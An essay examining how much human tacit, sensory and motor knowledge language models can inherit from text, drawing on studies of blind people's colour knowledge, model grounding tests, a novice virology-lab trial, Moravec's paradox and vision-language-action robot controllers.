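People exercise some skills in writing. When a referee attacks a weak argument, her report and the paper are both text, so a model can learn from the two together even if she couldn't explain how she spotted the flaw. The same is true of grammar and style. The text contains the whole performance, although not the thoughts behind it. When people exercise a skill outside writing, text contains only descriptions of it, with the same kinds of omissions that surgeons and laser builders make when they describe their work.

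This distinction differs from Collins's, which depends on whether anyone could state the knowledge. A model may need only enough examples of its use. Collins finds collective knowledge the hardest kind to state, but a community displays a lot of it when its members argue, joke and apologise in writing. Novels and letters, for example, give a model many examples of greetings, often with the other person's reaction.

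In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) thinks that this is no substitute for growing up in a society, and that the models lack a moral compass because they had no such upbringing. Its follow-up, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts models' failures into thirteen kinds and traces them mainly to the sources of their information. The sources matter, but they leave out more of some skills than of others.

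Grammar is the clearest case of a tacit skill that text records well. English speakers say "a lovely little old French clock" and would notice that "a French old little lovely clock" sounds wrong, but few could give the rule for ordering the adjectives. A model can learn the rule without anyone stating it, because writers follow it whenever they put several adjectives together. Budding (2025) writes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that there is fairly robust evidence that models learn and represent grammatical rules.

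A bread recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, which is most useful to people who have felt such dough before. Good writers offer substitutes for touch, such as times and temperatures, or tell the reader to stretch a piece of dough and see whether light shines through it. A model can learn this advice and pass it on, but recipes do not record how a baker adjusts the pressure of their hands as the dough changes. Collins thinks machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. That judgement may be easier to learn from text than kneading, since customers write complaints and reviews.

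A model that diagnoses well from written cases has learned only part of a doctor's judgement. Medical records list symptoms, test results and the doctor's conclusions, and published cases often add what happened to the patient. A model can learn from these how to get from the findings to a diagnosis. But the doctor has already decided which findings to write down. If the way a patient sat on the bed alarmed her, the notes may record only that she ordered a scan. When a surgeon decides how hard to push a colonoscope, he relies partly on the resistance he feels, which the record is unlikely to describe.

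Research taste, the ability to tell which problems and papers deserve attention, is the most disputed of the four. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One praised how professional it looked, but they all decided not to study it further. According to Collins and Thorne, the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The paper also resembled many earlier attacks on relativity that physicists no longer took seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire this judgement mostly through conversation within small groups of experts, which models have no access to.

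Yet several of the physicists' reasons rest on published information, such as the author's record and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources, but they object that a model that dismissed ideas for being rare in the literature would dismiss every radical innovation. The physicists run a similar risk, as two of them acknowledged, though they will consider even a wild idea from an author they respect. To find out whether models judge worse, researchers would have to compare models' and physicists' verdicts on papers whose later fate is known.

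Text is probably a worse source for the choices researchers never publish. A physicist who stops reading a paper after one page seldom writes down why, and a scientist who drops an idea over lunch doesn't publish an article about it. A model's training text therefore covers the projects people finished but few of those they wisely avoided. Recordings of laboratory conversations could help. Collins and Thorne expect models to be able to learn from speech, but think the models would need the right conversations in a sensible order, as an apprentice does.

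Collins and Thorne also suggest that models may suddenly seem cleverer because people have written more about the problem. Their example is a variation on a famous probability puzzle, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and other models got right about a year later. This explanation is plausible for a puzzle that people discuss online. They accept that better training can also improve performance, and reinforcement learning in particular doesn't require a published solution.

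### Can a model have tacit knowledge?

Budding argues that a model trained on text could have tacit knowledge, even though text is explicit. The argument uses a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990, in which tacit knowledge requires more than behaving in line with a rule but less than storing a statement of the rule.

Behaviour that fits a rule reveals little about what is inside a system, just as the answer 85 did not reveal which method a pupil had used. An old-fashioned expert system such as Cyc, by contrast, stores its rules as statements and looks them up. Davies's definition of tacit knowledge falls between these two cases. A system knows a rule tacitly if it does not store the rule as a statement but contains a structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the system's behaviour.

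Davies set three conditions. We must be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs by their meaning, and the system must respond to structure in its inputs. The third condition, causal systematicity, requires the same internal mechanism to operate whenever the same rule applies.

Suppose a system translates a hundred short sentences, each made from one of ten names and one of ten verbs. It could store a hundred separate translations, so that damage to one entry would spoil only one sentence. Or it could have one component for each name and each verb, so that damage to the component for "Anna" would spoil all ten sentences about Anna. Only the system with components would meet the condition, even though both systems give the same translations when intact.

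Davies thought that neural networks could not satisfy his conditions. Budding replies that the design of today's language models allows them to, and cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's representation of the Eiffel Tower's location, changing it to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions changed too. In one answer, for example, someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit would not have changed these answers if the model had stored each one separately, as in a table. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary.

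If she is right, a model can gain knowledge from explicit text without holding it as explicit statements. This removes one general objection to inheritance but does not show that a model can learn every tacit human skill. The location of the Eiffel Tower is tacit knowledge in the model but explicit in us, since we can easily state it. Grammar is a better example because knowledge of it may be tacit in both. Davies's definition concerns how a system holds a rule, not where the rule came from, so a model could have tacit knowledge of grammar and still know very little about how dough feels. Some philosophers object to calling such states knowledge, but the name makes little difference to whether a model has inherited the ability.

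### Written answers and laboratory work

*Faking versus making*, a blog post about expertise, describes a test in which physicists sent half a dozen questions about gravitational waves to Collins, a sociologist, and to a physicist. Other physicists read both sets of answers and could not reliably tell which were Collins's. Collins calls his ability to discuss the subject sensibly interactional expertise, and distinguishes it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. He had learned from years of conversation with physicists, not just from their papers, but passing the test did not mean that he could run their experiments.

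The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, tests language models on practical laboratory work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a recent language model, virologists wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Of these questions, 172 require looking at an image. Human experts scored 21.1 per cent on the remaining, text-only questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models have outperformed experts on tests of this sort.

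These scores are evidence that models have learned a lot of practical knowledge that is hard to find in a textbook. The experts scored low, so the questions are probably not routine. But somebody has already noticed each problem and described it in technical language, and the test requires only an answer, with no lab work.

Hong and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, both groups worked in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

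The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted about 27 per cent with models and 12 per cent without.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, more people in the group with models reached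 the stage. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

Tacit skill may partly explain the disappointing result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the researchers suggest that sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from written advice. However, growing cells requires these skills, and more than half of the people without models managed it, even though the researchers had expected it to be hard to learn without a teacher.

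The models also made ordinary mistakes. To assemble DNA, participants had to select the right fragments and reagents, which depends heavily on reading and comparing sequences. The models often gave them incorrect ones. Greater manual skill would not have solved that problem, so the trial's low success rates do not directly measure how much tacit knowledge text leaves out.

The test scores and the trial are consistent, because a model could outperform a virologist on written questions and still add little to what a beginner achieves at the bench. An expert who writes a test question supplies the right details, but a beginner may not notice a problem or may describe it badly. The beginner also has to judge whether the model's advice is sound and then carry it out. In the trial, 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models most were no more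 successful at growing cells.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models or more practised users may do better. It also had no group of beginners who could message a human virologist. If such a group had done as badly as the beginners using models, the main obstacle would probably have been learning laboratory work through written messages. If it had done much better, the more likely weakness would have been the models' knowledge or their skill in questioning a confused beginner.

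## Knowing how things look, sound and feel

Someone born blind can learn that orange is more like red than like green, and that bananas are yellow. But these facts don't let her work out which of two shirts is yellow, or experience the color. A language model trained only on text has no senses, so it may face the same limits with sounds, smells, tastes and textures too.

Comparing orange with red and green requires knowledge of how sensations relate to one another, but those relations alone can leave open which colour is which. If the colours formed a perfectly even circle, somebody who knew only the distances between them could turn the circle by a third, moving red to where green had been, and every distance would still be correct. Facts about objects, such as that blood is red and grass is green, connect positions on the circle to things in the world.

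Philosophers disagree about whether a person who knew every fact about colour would still learn something on first seeing red. The term *inheritance* concerns abilities rather than sensations, so it doesn't depend on the answer. But sight is also an ability, and a learner with no eyes or camera can't pick the ripe banana out of a bowl, however much it has read. Researchers call the connection between words and perception or action *grounding*.

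### What blind people know about appearance

Research has not supported the philosopher John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Locke thought such a person might repeat that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" meant the flower's texture. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind four-year-old called Kelli already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can detect it. Blind adults know that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts.

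Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested how far this knowledge goes. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile. They then compared the groups with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two groups' counts put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

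They also measured how easily sighted people could describe each feature. The score is the chance that two words drawn at random from people's descriptions of an animal's pile are the same. It is high when everyone says "white" and low when everyone uses a different word.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
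| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind participants did worst on colour. Colour is the easiest feature to describe, so they should have done best on it if they mainly remembered descriptions they had heard. Sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, and pigs and flamingos as pink ones, but the blind participants' piles showed no such pattern. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

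The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear had the most different shape, 70 per cent of sighted people chose the wolf, while 63 per cent of blind people chose the gorilla, the only primate. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, whereas three quarters of the sighted participants said skin. In this case inference worked better than eyesight, because sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

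Another possible reason for the poor result on colour is that sighted people seldom mention what colour animals are. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but reporting bias makes it plausible. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) made a similar argument in their reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*. If they are right, blind people may be able to learn from descriptions but hear too few of them.

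The group's next study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), tested knowledge of colour facts separately from understanding of colour. The researchers asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people to name the colours of familiar objects. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted participants. The researchers also asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for two strawberries or two stop signs and less likely for two books.

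They then described an imaginary island full of unfamiliar things, such as a green gem that its inhabitants used for power, and asked how likely the next gem was to be green. Nobody in either group could have seen or heard of these objects before, yet the two groups gave much the same answers. Both groups must have been applying a general idea of why things have the colours they do. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny concluded that talking to people conveys this understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

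Language even passes on associations that nobody sets out to teach. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. But blind people don't always use what they have learned. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but ignored colour when sorting them.

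These experiments can't show what a learner could get from language alone, because blind people have also handled bananas and stroked dogs, and evolution has prepared their brains to learn about such things. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that parts of the brain specialise in living things even in people who have never seen one. A language model has to get from text whatever evolution supplies to people.

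### What models recover from words

Text-trained models had learned how colours relate to one another by 2021, when Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colour. Colours close together on the map tended to have similar representations, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. In a study published in 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models judge the similarity of sensations described in writing. The models' judgements correlated with people's for pitch, loudness, timbre, consonants, colour and taste. They also reproduced the colour circle and the musical pitch spiral, which places notes an octave apart close together. Four of the six tests concerned hearing, and none concerned touch or smell.

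Much of this structure is easy to find in text. People call orange "reddish" but never "greenish", and any introduction to music theory explains octaves. Large models can also give the typical colours of many objects, despite reporting bias. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues) reports that a text-only version of GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. The model probably does better on such facts than most blind people, who encounter far less language.

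Hauptman, Bedny and colleagues asked how many colours an object is likely to have, a question about appearance they chose because people rarely answer it in writing. They used 60 objects, in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would help one object serve its purpose but would be useless or distracting on the other, as with a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. Nineteen blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for the objects that benefit from colour. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

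The researchers used 40 of the sighted people as a reference group. On average, the other sighted participants' answers correlated at 0.72 with the reference group's, and the blind participants' answers at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. It sometimes gave very strange answers, such as an enormous number of colours for scrapbooking tape. When the researchers compared only the differences within each pair, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the blind participants (0.6) but not detectably with the sighted (0.23). This may be because sighted people partly relied on memories of particular objects. GPT-4 explained its answer for the manual by referring to "most I've seen". It has never seen one, so its explanations are not good evidence of how it reached its answers.

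Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, tested a much wider range of knowledge. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words on 18 scales, using the same instructions that earlier researchers had given people. Seven scales measured properties such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, including awareness of the body's internal state, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular part of the body. The table gives rank correlations between the models' ratings and the average human ratings.

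| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory scales (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven sensory and motor scales (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models exceeded 0.90 on pleasantness. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes the same contrast between sensory and non-sensory scales in the 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* version of the study.

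People disagree with each other about how much they experience a flower with their hands or a road with their feet, so a low correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings does not necessarily mean that the model has learned little. Xu and colleagues therefore compared single runs of each model with individual people. For sight, touch, taste, internal sensations and actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4's ratings matched a person's about as closely as another person's did. They matched less closely for hearing and smell, and for actions of the legs, torso, head and mouth. All these ratings measure what people report about their bodies, not the ability to control a body.

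Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's improvement to training on images. Its ratings improved most on the scales most closely related to sight in the human data, and this pattern faded when they repeated the analysis using scales less related to sight as the reference. The evidence is suggestive, but OpenAI had disclosed little about how the two models differed, and images were unlikely to be the only change. GPT-3.5 also had far more room to improve on imagining things, where it scored 0.26, than on pleasantness. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no particular advantage on colour.

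The two research groups also disagree about what GPT-4 was trained on. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues treat GPT-4 as trained on text and images. A model that accepts only text may still have been trained on images. Unless the groups used differently trained versions, one of them is mistaken. Training on images would make GPT-4's answers about colourful objects weaker evidence of what language contains. Xu and colleagues need another explanation for its progress if it was trained only on text.

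Asking for a rating also tells the model which feature to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues instead tested what 21 models mention when they are free to choose. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked, for each, for four properties or situations that came to mind. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, internal states and emotion, social content, and mere verbal association. For each word, they compared the share of the models' answers in each category with the share of people's answers.

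The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions. They mentioned sights, sounds and movements about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better, and models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The human data came from a study of German words, which complicates the comparison because the models received them in English. But a second experiment, based on a different study, had a similar result, with a correlation of 0.91 for people and at most 0.33 for models.

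When Chlapanis and colleagues switched to ratings, the same models did much better. On 751 nouns and 14 scales, the best reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models generally did better. So the models had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't produce it unprompted, rather like the blind people who knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them.

This is a difference between models and people, but it doesn't show that text lacks the information. The human answers were short pieces of writing, and a model could in principle learn to produce similar ones. Today's leading models have also been trained on images and, after pretraining, trained extensively in other ways, including to be useful assistants. That could easily affect what they mention first.

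Learning from text also makes it easier to learn to see. Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues found that language models could write programs that drew crude but recognisable objects. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues pretrained models on different mixtures of text, then connected them to a component that processes images. Models trained on more code, mathematics and academic writing reasoned better about pictures. Descriptions of the visible world helped too, but adding more of them soon made little difference. How well the models recognised what was in a picture depended more on the image component and on later training with images.

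A model can therefore learn part of what it needs for vision from text, before it receives any images. If developers can then add sight with relatively little visual data, training on text has spared them some of the work that evolution did, even though it did not give the model sight.

### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun, the co-author of the essay that compared language models to a shallow mirror, thinks that text is simply too small a source. He supports this with a calculation that he has repeated, with changing figures, in posts and talks. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. In the more recent version, each fibre carries about one byte per second, which gives

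57.6 million seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes.

He assumes the model is trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens of about three bytes each, or 9 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in slightly more data than a large language model, even though a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read the model's training text.

In LeCun's earlier version, from 2024, the child had taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model. He then assumed that each nerve fibre carried ten bytes per second and that the model was trained on less text, 10^13 tokens of two bytes each. His estimate for the eye has since fallen by a factor of ten because he changed the rate per fibre, which is uncertain. The two totals are now so close that a modest change in the figures could put the model ahead.

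A more serious problem is that bytes measure a signal's size, not how much it reveals about anything in particular. In the notation used earlier, a signal T can have a very large entropy H(T) while I(Z;T), its information about some feature Z, is close to zero. A child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes by LeCun's figures but learns hardly anything. The complete works of Shakespeare take up about 5 million. Writers have also drawn some of the conclusions a learner would otherwise have to reach from observation. The 24-byte sentence "unsupported objects fall" sums up many hours of watching things drop.

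LeCun's own research gives another reason not to count raw bytes. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) says that learning from video by prediction has proved much harder than learning from text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of what the frame will show, such as the exact position of each leaf on a windy day, is impossible to predict. LeCun wants networks to discard such details and predict only a more abstract description of the scene. If he is right, a good learner should discard a large part of those 10^14 bytes.

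Visual data is also plentiful. People upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube roughly every half hour. If a lack of visual data were the main obstacle, developers could have overcome it years ago.

Visual data are also highly redundant, since each moment looks much like the one before. This makes the byte count misleading, but without any redundancy there would be no regularities to learn. When a child turns a cup around, for example, the view changes in small, regular ways that show the cup is solid and has a back. LeCun could reasonably drop the comparison of totals and argue that video contains information that text records badly, such as how a cloth folds or how water spills. That argument depends on what the data contain, which the calculation doesn't measure.

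People born blind show that a mind does not need all this visual data. They receive practically none of the 10^14 bytes, yet blindness from birth does not prevent normal intelligence. The blind adults in the 2019 study of animals had spent an average of 15.5 years in education. They were not a random sample, since the researchers recruited them at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind, but nothing in their results suggests that a lack of visual data had impaired their thinking. The knowledge they lacked was mostly detail about particular animals, especially the animals' colours.

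Blind people still get rich data from their other senses, though, so studying them can't settle whether text alone would be enough. They learn about shape and weight by handling things, and they can choose what to pick up next. LeCun describes how babies of about eight months drop one toy after another from a high chair and watch them fall. A blind baby can do the same experiment by listening for the thud. During pretraining, a model processes text about falling objects but can't drop one to test what happens.

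## Bodily skill and Moravec's paradox

To drop a toy from a high chair, a baby has to reach, grip and let go. A writer can report this in four words, but those words don't include the signals that moved the baby's arm. To produce a movement, a brain or a computer has to turn what it senses into commands for muscles or motors. It has to do this again a fraction of a second later, because the arm has moved and the toy may have slipped.

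Household robots illustrate how much a description leaves out. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. The robot has two arms, a body that moves up and down and a base on wheels, which the model controls by setting 18 or 19 numbers 50 times a second. If the robot takes two minutes to follow the six-word instruction "put the dishes in the sink", it receives 6,000 sets of numbers, or more than 100,000 numbers in all. Each set is right only for what the cameras showed and how the joints were bent at that moment. Text contains almost no examples of such commands paired with the situations they suit, because people don't write down what their own muscles are doing and couldn't do so.

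Text helps narrow down the commands a robot should use. A model that has read about spilt soup can infer that a full bowl should stay level and move slowly. Books on mechanics go further, and engineers use them to calculate the movements of factory robots, which find every part in a known place. In a kitchen, though, the right grip depends on how heavy and wet the plate is, which the robot can only find out by sensing it.

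### Old skills and new ones

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This is Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, picking up the knight is harder than choosing a move that beats a grandmaster.

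Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He thought the large sensory and motor regions of the brain encode a billion years of experience surviving in the world. (That figure is high, since Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago.) Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed that it works only because older, mostly unconscious skills support it. On this view, people find reasoning hard because it is new to them, while walking seems easy because selection has had so long to improve it.

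Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks that a skill's evolutionary age alone does not explain how hard it is for computers to match. Animals have been signalling to one another for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore also considers how much a skill contributes to survival and reproduction. Communicating well brings an animal little advantage while the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection on the skill was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly. Perception and movement are old and valuable, while the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for selection to have refined it much.

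Erdil also argues that the genome's small size limits what natural selection could have refined. By his figures, storing the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds about 400 megabytes. Three billion letters at two bits each is actually 750 megabytes, but that is still far too little. A genome of this size has room for the brain's layout, its methods of learning, some instincts, and the plans for eyes and hands.

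Erdil thinks the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than everyone else. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while nearly everyone can cross a room. So people rank chess as harder than language, and language as harder than controlling muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse. He suggests using the gap between average and outstanding people with equal training as a rough guide to how soon machines will take over a task.

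He expected early automation of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels, composing music and much of what senior managers do remotely. Jobs that demand a lot of perception and dexterity, such as those of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, would be automated later. Those demands protect these jobs, rather than the need to work in person. Teachers and pharmacists also usually work in person, but their jobs don't require complex movements.

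Models have since made rapid progress in mathematics and programming, as Erdil predicted. A simpler explanation is that these fields have more training data, since programmers publish their code and mathematicians their proofs, while plumbers leave no record of what their hands did. Erdil counts plentiful training data as a separate reason for early automation. Because the evolutionarily old, valuable skills are also the ones that text records worst, his forecast could come true even if their age made no difference.

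### The newborn zebra

Karpathy's zebra is better evidence that evolution supplies motor skill directly, because it runs within minutes of birth and has had almost no time for trial and error. Karpathy told Patel that this ability is "baked in" and that DNA must somehow encode the settings of the animal's neural network. When Patel pointed out how little information DNA can hold, Karpathy accepted that there must be some dramatic compression and that part of what the genome encodes is a way of learning.

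A zebra's genome evidently specifies a working controller for four legs, along with the rest of the animal, so a compact specification must exist. Nobody knows how to extract it from the DNA, and no text contains it.

It is less clear how much of human movement is inborn. Babies take about a year to walk, and natural selection cannot have prepared anyone for folding towels or plugging in a kettle. Karpathy thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, but he also thinks learning from rewards matters more for motor tasks, such as throwing a ball at a hoop, than for solving problems. A person who learns to fold a towel probably combines an inborn ability to control their hands with years of practice, and we can't infer from the zebra how much each contributes.

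### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one rating against the other. Researchers instead cite tasks that interest them, such as football, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, where the reverse is true. They seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. Leaving out those two groups makes human and machine difficulty appear to run in opposite directions, whether or not they do across tasks in general.

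Noughts and crosses appears in the essay as a task easy for both humans and AI. A programmer can solve it in an afternoon, but Tenenbaum noted that OpenAI's o1 could not play it. Difficulty "for AI" therefore depends on how the system was built, which would make the proposed graph hard to draw.

Erdil partly escapes this criticism, because he claims only that difficulty for humans correlates weakly with difficulty for machines, and his two criteria don't depend on which problems researchers enjoy. To test his version, someone would have to estimate when each of a sample of skills evolved and how strongly selection acted on it, then compare those estimates with when machines mastered the skills. He has not done this, and he calls his account speculative. People have given many examples of the paradox but have not yet tested it.

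Computer vision is an awkward case for both Moravec and Erdil. Natural selection has refined sight for half a billion years, yet computers became much better at recognising objects in about 2012 or 2013, and people stopped citing vision as an example of the paradox. The main ideas behind the improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but researchers had yet to run them on graphics processors. AI as Normal Technology warns that a similar breakthrough could come in robotics, so the paradox offers false comfort. Erdil could answer that labelled photographs had become plentiful by then, and that naming a cat in a photograph is only a small part of what animals use sight for.

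The essay also questions whether reasoning was ever easy for machines. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. These programs worked only in small worlds with completely specified rules, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which machines supposedly find hard. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the older abilities underneath it. Language models are evidence against the strongest form of this suggestion, since some have excelled in mathematics contests without ever controlling a body. But they learned from people who had bodies, and may have picked up some of these abilities from what those people wrote.

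### From language model to robot controller

Robots allow a more direct test of what text contributes. Developers can train two controllers on the same robot data, starting one from a network already trained on internet data and the other from random parameters. Controllers of the first kind that take both pictures and instructions as input are called vision-language-action models.

The builder attaches an image component to a language model. This component cuts a picture into patches and converts each patch into something the language model can process like a token. OpenVLA, for example, joins the language model Llama 2 to two image components, as *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes. Further training on captioned pictures and on questions about pictures teaches the combined network to connect the image component's output with words, after which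 it can describe a kitchen but cannot yet move anything.

To control a robot, a model also needs a way to output movements. *RT-2*, by Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), writes them as text. It divides each quantity, such as how far to move the gripper forwards, into 256 numbered steps. A command is eight numbers, such as 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The first controls whether the robot stops, the next three shift the gripper, the next three rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens.

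The builder then trains the network on demonstrations, in which people have made robots carry out tasks. Every recorded moment supplies what the robot sensed (o), the instruction (ℓ) and the commands that followed (a). Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average of

log π(a | o, ℓ),

where π is the probability that the network gives to those commands. This is the same objective as in pretraining, with commands in place of words. Brohan and colleagues used demonstrations that 13 robots had made in an office kitchen over 17 months. They kept web data in the mixture as well, so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned earlier. Forgetting is a common problem. *Actions as Language* (2025) proposes to reduce it by rewriting the robot's commands as ordinary descriptions, which resemble the text that the network already knows.

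While the robot runs, the network repeatedly receives a picture and produces a command. The largest version of RT-2 did this only one to three times a second. Newer models plan a short stretch of movement at once, often using a smaller, specialised network called an action expert. In π0.5, the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a plausible sequence of positions. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards those positions.

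π0.5 also divides its task into two parts. If s is a short written subtask, such as "pick up the plate", then

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ).

The factor π(s | o, ℓ) covers the choice of what to do next, for which the internet is a plausible source. The factor π(a | o, s) covers the movement itself, and the action expert handles it when the robot runs. The action expert starts training with random parameters, so it inherits nothing directly, although it can use what the rest of the network has extracted from the pictures. *APT* (2026) identifies this random start as a reason why such robots follow unfamiliar instructions badly, since training the action expert together with the older network can distort what that network had learned about language.

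The movement data has to come from sources other than text. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. These recordings and similar ones are slow to collect, so they made up only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training. Most of the rest came from other kinds of robot and from the web. A simulation can generate commands and their results with little effort, but the results are only as accurate as its models of friction, cloth and so on. Video of people is plentiful and shows the shape and order of movements, but it doesn't show how hard a hand is squeezing, and hand movements don't translate directly to a robot's gripper.

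### What the internet adds

Internet pretraining made no difference on tasks the robots had practised. RT-2, which had this pretraining, succeeded in 91 to 93 per cent of trials, and RT-1, an earlier model without it, succeeded in 92 per cent. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time and RT-1 32 per cent. The gap widened when instructions required knowledge missing from the demonstrations, such as "pick a healthy drink" or "move banana near the sum of two plus one". The better version of RT-2 carried out 60 per cent of these instructions and RT-1 17 per cent.

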